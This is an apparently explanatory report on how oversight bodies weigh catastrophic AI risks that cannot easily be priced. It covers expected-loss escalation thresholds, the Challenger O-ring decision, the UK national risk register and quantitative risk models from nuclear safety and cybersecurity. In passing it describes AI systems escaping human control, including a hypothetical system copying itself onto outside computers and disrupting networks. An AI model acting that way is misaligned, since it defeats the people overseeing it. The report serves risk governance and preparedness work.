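# How oversight bodies should weigh catastrophic AI risks that resist dollar quantification

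## Oversight bodies, expected loss and risks with no record

An oversight body is a group with authority to question, set conditions on or stop what others do. Company boards and their risk committees have that authority over managers. Regulators have it over companies, within the powers that legislatures give them, and legislatures can also summon witnesses and change the law. Some governments also have a national risk office, which ranks threats to the whole country, from floods to pandemics. The remit of all these bodies includes artificial intelligence (AI) and catastrophic AI risk, which is the possibility that AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass deaths, very large economic loss or lasting loss of human control.

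Oversight bodies often want a risk stated in dollars before they will discuss it. That is reasonable for a factory fire or a data breach, but staff may be unable to give an honest figure for a catastrophe that has never happened, whose causes experts dispute and whose victims would mostly have no connection to the company. This raises the questions of whether the demand keeps such risks off the agenda and what a board or regulator could ask for instead.

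### How a risk reaches the people who can act on it

The shareholder adviser ISS reviewed 3,048 US companies for *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) and found that 245 of them, or 8%, disclosed board-level oversight of AI. The share was higher among the largest companies, at 54% of the S&P 100, according to Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026). Of those companies, 63% gave the job to a particular committee, usually audit or technology. Both counts rely on what companies publish, so they miss boards that oversee AI without announcing it. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that 37% of S&P 500 companies cite AI experience for at least one director, but only 5% of all directors have it, so most directors depend on the information staff give them.

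In cybersecurity, the route by which risks are reported from staff to the board is well documented. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the steps. The people who run a system enter each risk in a risk register, a table that lists its likelihood, its impact, the planned response and the person responsible. Managers merge the registers of several systems into one for the business unit, then merge those into one for the whole enterprise. They use the enterprise register to draw up a short ranked list, the risk profile, which top officers and directors use to decide where attention and money go.

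Escalation means passing a risk up to the body with authority to act on it. Whenever risk registers are merged, somebody decides which risks go further up. In its companion guidance, *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for ERM and Governance Oversight* (2025), NIST expects managers to find that some risks occur so infrequently, or matter so little, that they do not belong in the next register up. On that wording, the "or" makes rarity alone enough to leave a risk out. But NIST also says that any manager should be able to see the raw entries, and that formulas are no substitute for judgement.

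The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the biggest AI developers a more specific template. It is part of a voluntary code they can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. A board committee or similar independent body oversees the risk, and an executive such as the head of research is responsible for managing it. A different executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors the risk, and an internal auditor or equivalent assures the board that the arrangements work. Developers who sign the code give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. They also report serious incidents within deadlines that don't depend on a dollar amount and range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to health or property.

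### Exposure and expected loss

Quantified exposure is a risk stated as money that could be lost, usually with a probability. NIST uses "exposure" more loosely, for any combination of likelihood and impact, and accepts ratings such as high, moderate and low. The FAIR Institute, which promotes financial measurement of cyber risk, asks NIST in *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* to encourage monetary figures wherever feasible.

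The usual way to reduce a risk to one such figure is expected loss: each possible loss multiplied by its probability, summed over all possible losses. With losses L₁, L₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

Suppose a company has a 30% chance of a $1 billion outage next year and otherwise loses nothing. Its expected loss is 0.3 × $1 billion, or $300 million. The company will actually lose either $1 billion or nothing, and $300 million is the average over many such years. That average is very useful to an insurer with hundreds of similar risks, but less useful to someone who faces the risk once.

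Estimating losses in a common unit lets a board compare an outage with a lawsuit, and writing the estimates down lets others check later who judged well. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) also argues that attaching probabilities and losses to detailed scenarios tempers both overreaction and complacency.

### Known odds, uncertain odds and deep uncertainty

Calculating an expected loss requires a probability, and the evidence behind probabilities varies widely. A motor insurer with millions of policies knows the odds, or comes close, because it can count last year's accidents and next year's will resemble them.

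When odds are uncertain, people know what could happen but have little evidence of how often. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. An observer has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is 1/3 if the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Counting only the known star gives 1/6, and counting all three hidden faces as stars too gives 4/6. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility, and the gap between them measures the observer's ignorance. Closing that gap requires seeing the hidden faces, because no calculation can supply the missing evidence.

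Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the outcomes are. Carpenter and colleagues place frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, at the far end of the range of uncertainty, where analysts cannot even list the events whose probabilities they want to estimate. The spread of expert opinion fits that description. Lohn cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. An analyst who multiplied each estimate by the same loss, say $1 trillion, would get an expected loss of $250 billion from the first group and $1 billion from the second.

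### Why an AI catastrophe resists a dollar figure

The most obvious difficulty is that there is no record of past AI catastrophes. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a regulator who worries that a new drug harms the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and what it costs. Drug trials also supply enough cases for statistics. Climate researchers have physical models and defined quantities such as sea level. Oversight bodies have none of these for an AI catastrophe, and data on smaller incidents is of limited help. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part, and that damage estimates vary widely between sources. People may also take an empty record as good news. Carpenter and colleagues call this the Lucretius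 problem, Nassim Taleb's name for the belief that nothing worse than the worst past event can happen.

Even a decent record would soon be outdated, because AI systems change so quickly. Accident data on last year's cars describe next year's cars fairly well, but Jackson and colleagues point out that steady improvement in the technology underlying AI can suddenly shift the probabilities. Developers who follow the European Commission's code acknowledge this by agreeing to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed in the relevant respects or one of a few other exceptions applies.

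A separate problem is that the paths to harm are open-ended. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a disaster by starting from a defined failure, such as damage to the reactor core, and working back through the combinations of faults that could cause it. They can do this because they can list most of the faults in advance. There is no such list for a general-purpose AI system, and much of the path to harm depends on what people do. In one much-discussed scenario, a terrorist who wants a biological weapon but lacks the skill to make one gets that skill from an AI model. The probability of this depends on the terrorist, the laboratory and the police as much as on the model. Probabilities must also sum to one across a complete list of distinct outcomes, so if the list has gaps, they are wrong by an unknown amount.

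Expected loss is also the same whether firms' losses happen separately or all at once. Suppose 1,000 firms rely on the same AI service, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million through it. Their combined expected loss is $100 million a year. If the failures are unrelated, about ten firms lose money in a typical year, and an insurer can cover them from premiums. If a single flaw affects all 1,000 firms at once, they lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining one. In both cases, each firm's own register shows an expected loss of only $100,000 a year.

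US terrorism insurers face a similar problem. Under a federal programme, they must estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce one scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, leading to claims for property, lost business and injured workers from a single event. Insurers mainly have to report how much they would lose, and they don't have to estimate the probability of the attack.

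When governments write ordinary safety rules, they put a money value on deaths by looking at what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. Economists have no such trades to observe for the death of millions or a lasting loss of human control. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary, California's legislators set separate thresholds for deaths and dollars when they defined catastrophic risk for AI developers as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

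Expected loss doesn't reflect whether a loss is irreversible, even when the loss can be priced. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $300 billion has the same expected loss as the outage above, $300 million. But a company can recover from the outage and run its systems better afterwards, whereas few companies would survive the larger loss. A society that had permanently lost control of its AI systems would have no later chance to do better. An analyst can allow for this by giving ruinous losses extra weight, but somebody still has to choose the weight, and data can't settle that choice.

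Finally, much of the loss would fall outside the firm. NIST describes the purpose of enterprise risk management as safeguarding the enterprise's own mission, finances and reputation. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so if a company worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of harm to other people, its owners bear at most a twentieth of it. The company may be able to compute its own loss, but that figure would leave out most of the harm to the public. Better forecasting inside the company cannot fix this. An oversight body has to count other people's losses, which is one reason Carpenter and colleagues expect governments to need their own estimates.

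### No probability, no price and no agreed model

When staff tell a board that a risk "cannot be quantified", they may mean different things, and a board that does not ask what they mean is likely to request the wrong follow-up work.

They may mean that they have no probability. The event is easy to describe, and perhaps even to put a dollar figure on, but the record is too short or too old to show how likely it is. More evidence helps, and so does reporting the existing evidence more honestly. Lohn suggests also asking how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. If both are weak, the board doesn't know how likely the event is and can't conclude that it is safe. The board can also do as terrorism insurers do and consider the size of the loss without estimating its probability.

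In other cases, everyone may agree on what would happen and roughly how likely it is, but have no defensible way to put a dollar value on the harm. More forecasting would not help. The oversight body can leave the harm in its natural units, such as deaths or weeks without electricity, and decide how much of it to tolerate. That is a judgement about values, and analysts have no special authority to make it for the body.

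The hardest case is when there is no agreed model of how AI would lead to harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts the debate into three camps. The "mirage" camp thinks AI is overhyped and worries about fraud and wasted capital. The "normal technology" camp compares AI to steam or electricity, and expects trouble from careless deployment and from dangerous capabilities reaching more people. The "autonomous power" camp fears systems that escape human control. An oversight body does better to test each option under each camp's assumptions and look for one that has tolerable results under all of them. Averaging the camps' probabilities would give a number that none of them believes, and no guidance on what to watch for. The Federation also asks whether the evidence that could settle the dispute will arrive before it is too late to change course.

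## How a dollar threshold for escalation filters risks

Under a dollar threshold, staff escalate a risk only if its quantified exposure exceeds a set sum. Directors can't read every line of an enterprise risk register, and a threshold gives staff a test they can apply without guessing what the board cares about. Whether it also keeps unlikely catastrophes off the board's agenda depends mostly on how staff calculate each risk's exposure.

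### An invented release decision

An AI company has trained a new model and must decide what to do with it. All numbers are invented, and amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Option | Gain | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: release now | 1,000 | p | 900 |
| B: release with safeguards | 800 | p/5 | 780 |
| C: do not release | 0 | none | 0 |

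The safeguards cost $200 million in forgone gains and remove four fifths of the risk. A catastrophe would cost L = $100 billion, counting the harm to everyone. L is a placeholder, and 0.1% is only the company's best guess at p. The last column shows the gain minus the expected loss, which is 1,000 − pL for option A and 800 − pL/5 for option B.

Suppose staff escalate to the board only risks with an expected loss above $200 million. The $1 billion outage from the previous section qualifies, with an expected loss of $300 million. The catastrophe has an expected loss of 0.1% × $100 billion, or $100 million, so it stays with the managers. The board therefore doesn't hear about an event that would cost a hundred times as much as the outage.

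If the numbers are sound, the rule does little harm. Option A beats option B as long as 1,000 − pL is greater than 800 − pL/5, which means an expected loss below $250 million, or p below 0.25%. Any version of this risk that the rule keeps from the board has an expected loss of $200 million or less, so releasing now was the best option, and a fully informed board that went by expected value would have made the same choice as the managers. Even a badly placed threshold would not cost much here. If the company set it at $300 million, managers would wrongly keep some cases to themselves, but option B would be better by at most $40 million in those cases.

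This defence of the rule assumes that directors are content to judge risks by expected loss. Some would want to hear about a one-in-a-thousand chance of an irreversible disaster whatever its expected loss. The defence also assumes that the estimates of p and L are sound, which is much harder to ensure.

### How the same risk can fall below the line

In every row of the next table, option B is better than option A when all the harm is counted, so a working escalation rule would send the risk to the board.

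| What staff know | What they enter in the register | Expected loss entered | Escalated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is 0.5% | 0.5% × $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| p is 0.5% | 0.5% × $10 billion, the company's whole value | $50 million | No |
| p is 0.5% | Nothing, because nobody will sign a probability | None | No |
| p is 0.3%, split evenly between three causes | Three entries of 0.1% × $100 billion | $100 million each | No |
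| Nine experts in ten say 0.01% and one says 5% | The mean, 0.509% | $509 million | Yes |
| Nine experts in ten say 0.01% and one says 5% | The likeliest value, 0.01% | $10 million | No |

Enterprise risk management normally counts only the company's own losses, so staff who follow it can enter the $50 million in the second row in good faith. With the loss capped at $50 million, the risk reaches the board only once p passes 2%. At that probability, the expected harm to everyone is $2 billion, twice the gain from release, and even shelving the model would be better than option A.

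The blank entry is probably the easiest to overlook. A register needs a figure and a person who answers for it. The head of research may privately put the chance at about half a percent but refuse to write that in a document that auditors will read and a court might one day see. Without a figure, the entry can't exceed the $200 million threshold, so the risk is not escalated. Anyone who later scans the register may take the blank for a low risk, when it means only that nobody would commit to a number. The threshold is therefore most likely to filter out the risks with the thinnest evidence, however large they are.

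Staff can also split a risk innocently. They might list misuse for biological weapons, misuse for cyberattacks and loss of control separately because a different person manages each, which is sensible for managing them. But each entry then falls below the threshold, even though together they total $300 million, enough to make the safeguards worth buying.

The last two rows use identical evidence. People who have to give one number for an uncertain quantity often give the likeliest value, and here nine experts in ten agree on it. Expected loss requires the mean:

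0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.509%

Nearly all of that expected loss comes from the one dissenter, so using the most likely value (or the median, which is the same here) discards almost all of it. Even if the company thought the dissenter was wrong and cut their weight from a tenth to 4%, the expected loss would still be about $210 million, just over the threshold.

None of the ten experts believes the mean estimate of 0.509%. The directors would want to know that one expert puts the chance at 5%, because if that expert is right, the expected loss from releasing now is $5 billion and the company should not release the model at all. Using the mean at least brings the disagreement to their attention.

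Staff can also push the figure upwards. Since L is a placeholder, someone who wants the board's attention can replace $100 billion with $1 trillion, which raises the expected loss to $1 billion even at the company's own best guess of 0.1%. Without an agreed way to set L, whether a risk crosses a dollar threshold may depend on how determined staff are to be heard.

### Challenger and the engineer who had no number

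The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was for temperatures below freezing.

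Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers on that call, later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had been asked to quantify his concerns: "I couldn't quantify it. I had no data to quantify it." He did have physical evidence. After the coldest earlier flight, he had inspected the boosters and found jet-black grease between the O-rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first seal. He had also been trying since October to get data on how well the rings sprang back into shape. In *Telecon Meeting*, his later account, Boisjoly adds that NASA asked for numbers several times, and that Thiokol's general manager gave him a scolding look when he admitted that he had no more data.

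The burden of proof had also moved. NASA normally made contractors show that they were ready to fly, but Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, testified that on that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out in the hearing that nobody could have, because five of the seals held even on the day of the accident. Before a launch, an engineer can only have evidence that a seal might fail. After about half an hour of private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended launching.

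Nobody on the call had the final say over the launch. NASA's project managers reported to a programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, who reported to the head of space flight in Washington. Stanley Reinartz ran the shuttle projects office at NASA's Marshall centre, and his deputy had told him he should alert Aldrich. Reinartz confirmed to a commissioner that he was the person who decided not to escalate the matter.

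Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, did call Aldrich that night. He said that high winds had driven back the ships that recovered the boosters from the sea, so NASA would probably lose the parachutes. Mulloy raised this because the weather exceeded a limit in the launch commit criteria, NASA's written list of conditions for a launch. He did not mention the two-hour argument about the O-rings, which concerned a threat to the crew. The list had no limit for joint temperature, so he saw no violation and thought the question belonged at his own level. The next morning, NASA's ice inspectors measured a surface temperature of about 8°F (−13°C) near the rear of the right-hand booster. They didn't report it, because no criterion covered surface temperature either.

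That phone call is the closest example in the record to how a dollar threshold works. Managers had a written list of what to report to their superiors, and they reported the item that was on it. The same thing had happened over a longer period with damage to the O-rings. Aldrich testified that the booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the anomaly log that would have reached his office.

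### Could the engineers have given a number?

A good reply to all this is that the engineers could have quantified their concern with data they already had. Cherry, in *Challenger*, reprints the introduction to a 1989 article by Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley that makes this case. During the teleconference, participants looked at a plot of O-ring damage against temperature that left out the flights without damage, apparently because whoever prepared it believed those flights held no information. The seven remaining points form a rough U shape, with damage on both cold and warm days, and the participants saw no effect of temperature. Most flights had no damage, and those flights cluster at the warm end, so including them makes the risk in cold weather much easier to see.

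Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley then fitted a statistical model to the 23 earlier launches with available data. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, the forecast launch temperature. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to roughly 2%. A National Academies committee that reviewed NASA's risk methods after the accident also used the O-rings as a worked example of trend analysis and probabilistic risk assessment, so the techniques were not unusual.

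NASA's request for a number seems reasonable, and a good answer could have saved the Challenger crew. But the statisticians published their answer three years later, knowing which part had failed, and their estimate extrapolates to 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data. Thiokol's engineering groups had less than an hour to prepare their charts. They could have made a complete plot of the data that evening, but probably not a defensible probability estimate. Asking for a number does no harm if it prompts people to look for the missing data, but here the managers took the lack of a number as a reason to launch.

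Challenger is weak evidence about dollar thresholds because nobody on the call asked for a dollar figure. The Commission also found other causes, including Thiokol's wish to accommodate a major customer and a tendency among Marshall's managers to contain serious problems instead of passing them on. Much of the testimony came from people explaining their own part in the disaster. Four senior officials said they had not known of Thiokol's objections, and the launch director said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. They may well have been telling the truth, but after the disaster this was also the easiest thing for them to say.

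The case is famous because Challenger was lost, which makes it a poor guide to how often such warnings are right. Mulloy testified that project managers settled many problems without telling Aldrich, and that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing criteria. Some of those problems must have worried an engineer who couldn't quantify them, then turned out to be harmless. A rule broad enough to cover the O-ring warning would also have required managers to escalate an unknown number of these harmless problems.

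### What gets into the UK's national risk assessment

National governments face the same problem of sorting risks, but across a wider range of threats. The UK keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment, whose latest public version is the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). An exhibit from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *2019 NSRA*, made public some of the rules for including a risk in the classified assessment. According to the exhibit's full title, the method is from the 2019 edition.

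These rules do not use money as the test. The UK Government scores each risk from zero to five on several kinds of harm, including deaths, disruption to essential services and economic cost, without putting a price on lives. But to enter the assessment, a risk must have a credible possibility of occurring within two years, which generally means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. Elsewhere the same document misprints this floor as 0.00001%, or one in ten million, when it should be 0.001%.

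The UK's floor is low, at a yearly chance of 0.001%. If the 0.1% in the release case were a yearly chance, it would be a hundred times that floor. The company's dollar rule, with L at $100 billion, excludes everything up to 0.2%, or 200 times the UK floor. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a national power outage as a low-likelihood risk with catastrophic impact, and the register includes it. Rarity alone would therefore not keep an AI catastrophe out of the assessment.

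Under the 2019 guidance, officials may leave out a risk because there is "not enough evidence to be able to assess it". This has the same effect as the blank register entry, but here it is written policy. The guidance limits this rule in two ways. Excluded risks go on a list of "risks under review" for later reconsideration, so an exclusion need not be permanent. Attacks can also be included without a probability if there is credible evidence that somebody has the intent and capability to carry one out and that the country is vulnerable. Intelligence agencies can often judge a group's intent and capability long before anyone could estimate the odds of an attack.

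That second route helps with some AI risks more than others. A terrorist group that used an AI model to develop a biological weapon would be an attacker in the usual sense, and the register already has entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. An AI system that escaped its developer's control is harder to classify because it might have no human attacker behind it. Officials would then presumably need evidence of the event's probability, which is the evidence they are least likely to have.

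Some of the 2019 rules are now out of date. The UK Government (2023) described a large review of the method, with external scrutiny from the Royal Academy of Engineering. Officials now assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but still assess malicious risks over two, reasoning that such threats change faster. The review also limited the register to acute risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response, and removed chronic risks, which build up over years.

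### Where the UK puts AI

The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses it by a different method from acute risks. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, including the effects of AI's use and capability. Whenever officials update the acute risk register, those responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks such as AI could make it worse. The 2026 guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can make faster and easier for less skilled attackers to carry out.

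This arrangement suits harms that grow gradually or work through a familiar kind of emergency, but it is less suited to a sudden loss of control. An AI system that copied itself onto outside computers and began disrupting networks would be a discrete event that needed an emergency response, which is roughly the government's own definition of an acute risk.

In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios of that kind. In his answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) did not say that it would. He pointed to AI's place among the chronic risks and to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which does include loss of control. So the government has recorded the risk, but in a different register from floods and power cuts.

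In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that the demand for a likelihood, the short horizon, the floor and the chronic label together exclude hard-to-anticipate AI scenarios "by definition". This is partly overstated, because the two-year horizon they cite now applies only to malicious risks, and they note that some forecasts put advanced AI risks well above the floor. Their point about the chronic label is stronger. They write that, because of this label, the UK can currently prepare for a sudden AI crisis only through its National Capabilities Assessment, a separate exercise that tests how well the government could respond to emergencies.

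The entry rules show how officials could exclude a risk, but not how often they do. A determined department may get a highly uncertain risk included by finding some evidence for it, while a well-evidenced risk may be left out for years because nobody proposes it.

### Evidence beyond single cases

There is little systematic evidence on what escalation thresholds do. A proper test would follow many organisations, some with a dollar threshold and some without, and compare which risks reached their boards and what happened afterwards. Nobody seems to have run such a test, and it would be hard to run for catastrophes because almost none of the risks in the sample would materialise.

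The closest evidence on governments is *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, in which Hilton told a parliamentary inquiry that the UK's risk assessment did not sufficiently explore risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate, or unlikely risks with a high impact. The submission drew on twelve interviews with civil servants and a study of how well the country had prepared for COVID-19. The civil servants could describe how the system works, but their interviews can't establish how many risks it misses, and fresh memories of the pandemic may have influenced their answers.

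Boyd and Wilson ranked six hypothetical risks under different assumptions and found that the order changed. They varied the time horizon from one year to 50, the discount rate on future harm from zero to 3%, the severity of the scenario, and the rule for producing the ranking. The horizon matters a lot because a risk with a 0.1% chance each year has nearly a 5% chance of occurring at some point in 50 years. The exercise shows that a ranking can depend on choices its readers never see, but because the risks are hypothetical, it doesn't show how much real rankings depend on such choices.

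Experiments on individual choices provide the largest samples. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments in which more than 23,000 participants made managerial, policy and consumer decisions. Each decision involved a trade-off, such as choosing between two employees with different strengths. The researchers presented one side of the trade-off as a number and the other in words or pictures, and varied which side was the number. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Numbers Drive Behavioral Decision-making*, participants consistently gave more weight to the numbers than to verbal descriptions, star ratings or bar charts.

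These participants were not directors deciding about a catastrophe, and they saw both kinds of information, whereas a dollar threshold determines which risks reach a board at all. Still, the result suggests that abolishing the threshold would solve only part of the problem. If directors behave as the participants did, they will tend to give more attention to a $300 million outage than to a catastrophe that staff can describe only in words, even when both are on the agenda.

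## Putting numbers on an AI catastrophe

If directors give numbers more weight than words, one remedy is to put a number on the catastrophe too. The best argument for trying, even if the number is rough, is that any decision already implies one. In the release case, a board that goes by expected value and releases the model without safeguards is acting as though p, the chance of catastrophe, is below 0.25%, even if nobody at the meeting mentions a probability. Writing down an estimate such as 0.1% at least gives a sceptical director something to challenge.

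*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) argues that published figures let experts pinpoint where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may not notice that their probability estimates differ by a factor of 100. If one writes 0.1% and the other 10%, and both show how they got there, they may discover that they disagree only about how often the police would catch the attacker, and they can then investigate that question.

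Numbers also help oversight bodies choose safeguards. AI companies mostly test what a model can do and add protections once its abilities pass a set level. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that a test score measures a source of risk and leaves out who would misuse the model, what they would target and how harm would follow. Murray and colleagues add that without an estimate of the risk itself, nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the reduction is enough. In the release case, the safeguards cost $200 million, and a board could not decide whether to pay for them if it knew only that they offered "significant risk reduction."

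A figure can mislead by looking better founded than it is. Once 0.1% is in a risk register, few readers will know whether it came from ten years of records or an afternoon's discussion. The nuclear power industry has the longest experience with both the benefits and the dangers of such figures.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). The country had no record of reactor disasters, so a team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT estimated their likelihood from smaller failures. Jackson and colleagues call the study the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophe in a complex engineered system, and say it inspired their own work on AI.

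A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to its causes. Suppose a reactor loses cooling if both its pumps fail or if the power goes out. Each pump fails 1% of the times it is needed, and the power fails 0.1% of the time. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time, so cooling fails about 0.11% of the time.

An event tree runs forwards from a first event, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, cooling then fails 0.11% of the time, and the containment building fails in a tenth of those cases, radiation escapes about once in 9 million years. Nobody could observe that rate directly, so engineers use the trees to estimate it from pump tests and maintenance logs.

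Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The executive summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with other dangers, and rated a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed as many.

That comparison drew heavy criticism. Some critics said the team had underrated single causes that disable several safeguards together. If a fire that destroys one pump also destroys the other, the 0.01% in the example above could be closer to 1%. Such a failure had happened in March 1975, when a worker's candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that disabled many safety systems. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but judged the error ranges far too narrow, and could not say whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The Commission withdrew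 its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979 and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable.

Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The study's ranking of causes therefore held up better than its headline figure. In 1995 the Commission adopted a policy to use such methods more widely in regulation.

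Later experience also provides a rough check on the headline figure. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is loose because Chernobyl's design was very different from the two American reactors the team studied. Still, it suggests the estimate was off by a factor of about five, which is good for an estimate made almost from scratch.

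### From cyber losses to AI scenarios

The closest equivalent in corporate risk management is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method promoted by the FAIR Institute for estimating cyber risk in dollars. Analysts split a risk into how often attackers act, how often they succeed and how much each success costs. Twenty attempts a year, a 5% success rate and $2 million per success would give an average loss of $2 million a year. Analysts usually enter a range for each factor, then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. From the resulting spread of losses, a board can see what a bad year might cost as well as an average one.

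FAIR suits a company that sees many attacks and expects next year's to be similar. According to Jackson and colleagues, it assumes that attackers are human and behave fairly consistently, and it cannot trace how a new AI ability would open up a particular route of attack.

Scenario-based estimation tries to add that route. Murray and colleagues applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. For each kind they first estimated the yearly damage when attackers have little or no help from AI, using past cases and intelligence about real attackers. They split the damage into four factors:

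- the number of attackers
- the attacks each one launches in a year
- the chance that an attack succeeds
- the damage from each success

They built up the chance of success from the steps of an attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

To account for AI, experts looked at tasks from Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill, and estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could do those tasks. This method is called expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities from specialists. A simulation then combined their estimates into a range for total damage. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the same procedure for AI risks in general.

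Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the scenarios, discussed their differences and estimated again. Their answers varied much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 100%. They also varied more as the AI tasks got harder. To extend the work at lower cost, the researchers had language models play the part of experts. The models' probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimated increases in the quantities were usually smaller and their answers expressed more certainty. The gap between the human and model estimates of total risk widened with harder tasks, which correspond to more capable AI, so the models differ most from the human panel in the cases where a board most needs help.

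The AI systems available at the time raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

### Networks, bands and imagined disasters

Scenario estimates go out of date whenever a new model appears. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to update them systematically. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each variable is a node and arrows show which variables influence which. Each node has a probability for each of its possible states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. When someone enters new evidence at one node, a computer revises the probabilities at the others.

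Take a network with only two variables. An analyst gives a 10% chance that a new model can match an expert hacker. The chance of a serious attack this year is 4% if it can and 1% if it cannot, which makes 1.3% overall. The model then passes a hacking test that capable models pass 80% of the time and other models pass 20% of the time. The chance that it is capable becomes

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

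and the chance of a serious attack rises to 1.9%. Staff don't have to argue about how alarmed to be by the test, because they decided in advance what a pass would mean. Analysts can also treat an expert's opinion as worth a certain number of real observations, so that data gradually outweighs it.

In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 separate probabilities, and for AI most of them would be guesses. Jackson and colleagues also point out that a standard network cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to model attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

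*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the nuclear industry's approach to risk assessment to AI but does without exact probabilities. Assessors examine a system's abilities, specialist knowledge, access to tools and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they trace chains of events forwards from the system and backwards from possible harms. They then multiply the chance that a dangerous ability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm.

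They then assign the result to a likelihood band and to one of six harm levels. Most likelihood bands span a factor of ten. The lowest harm level starts at one death or $10 million in damage, and the highest starts at 500 million deaths or $400 trillion. A table converts each combination of likelihood and harm into a risk level from 0 to 9.

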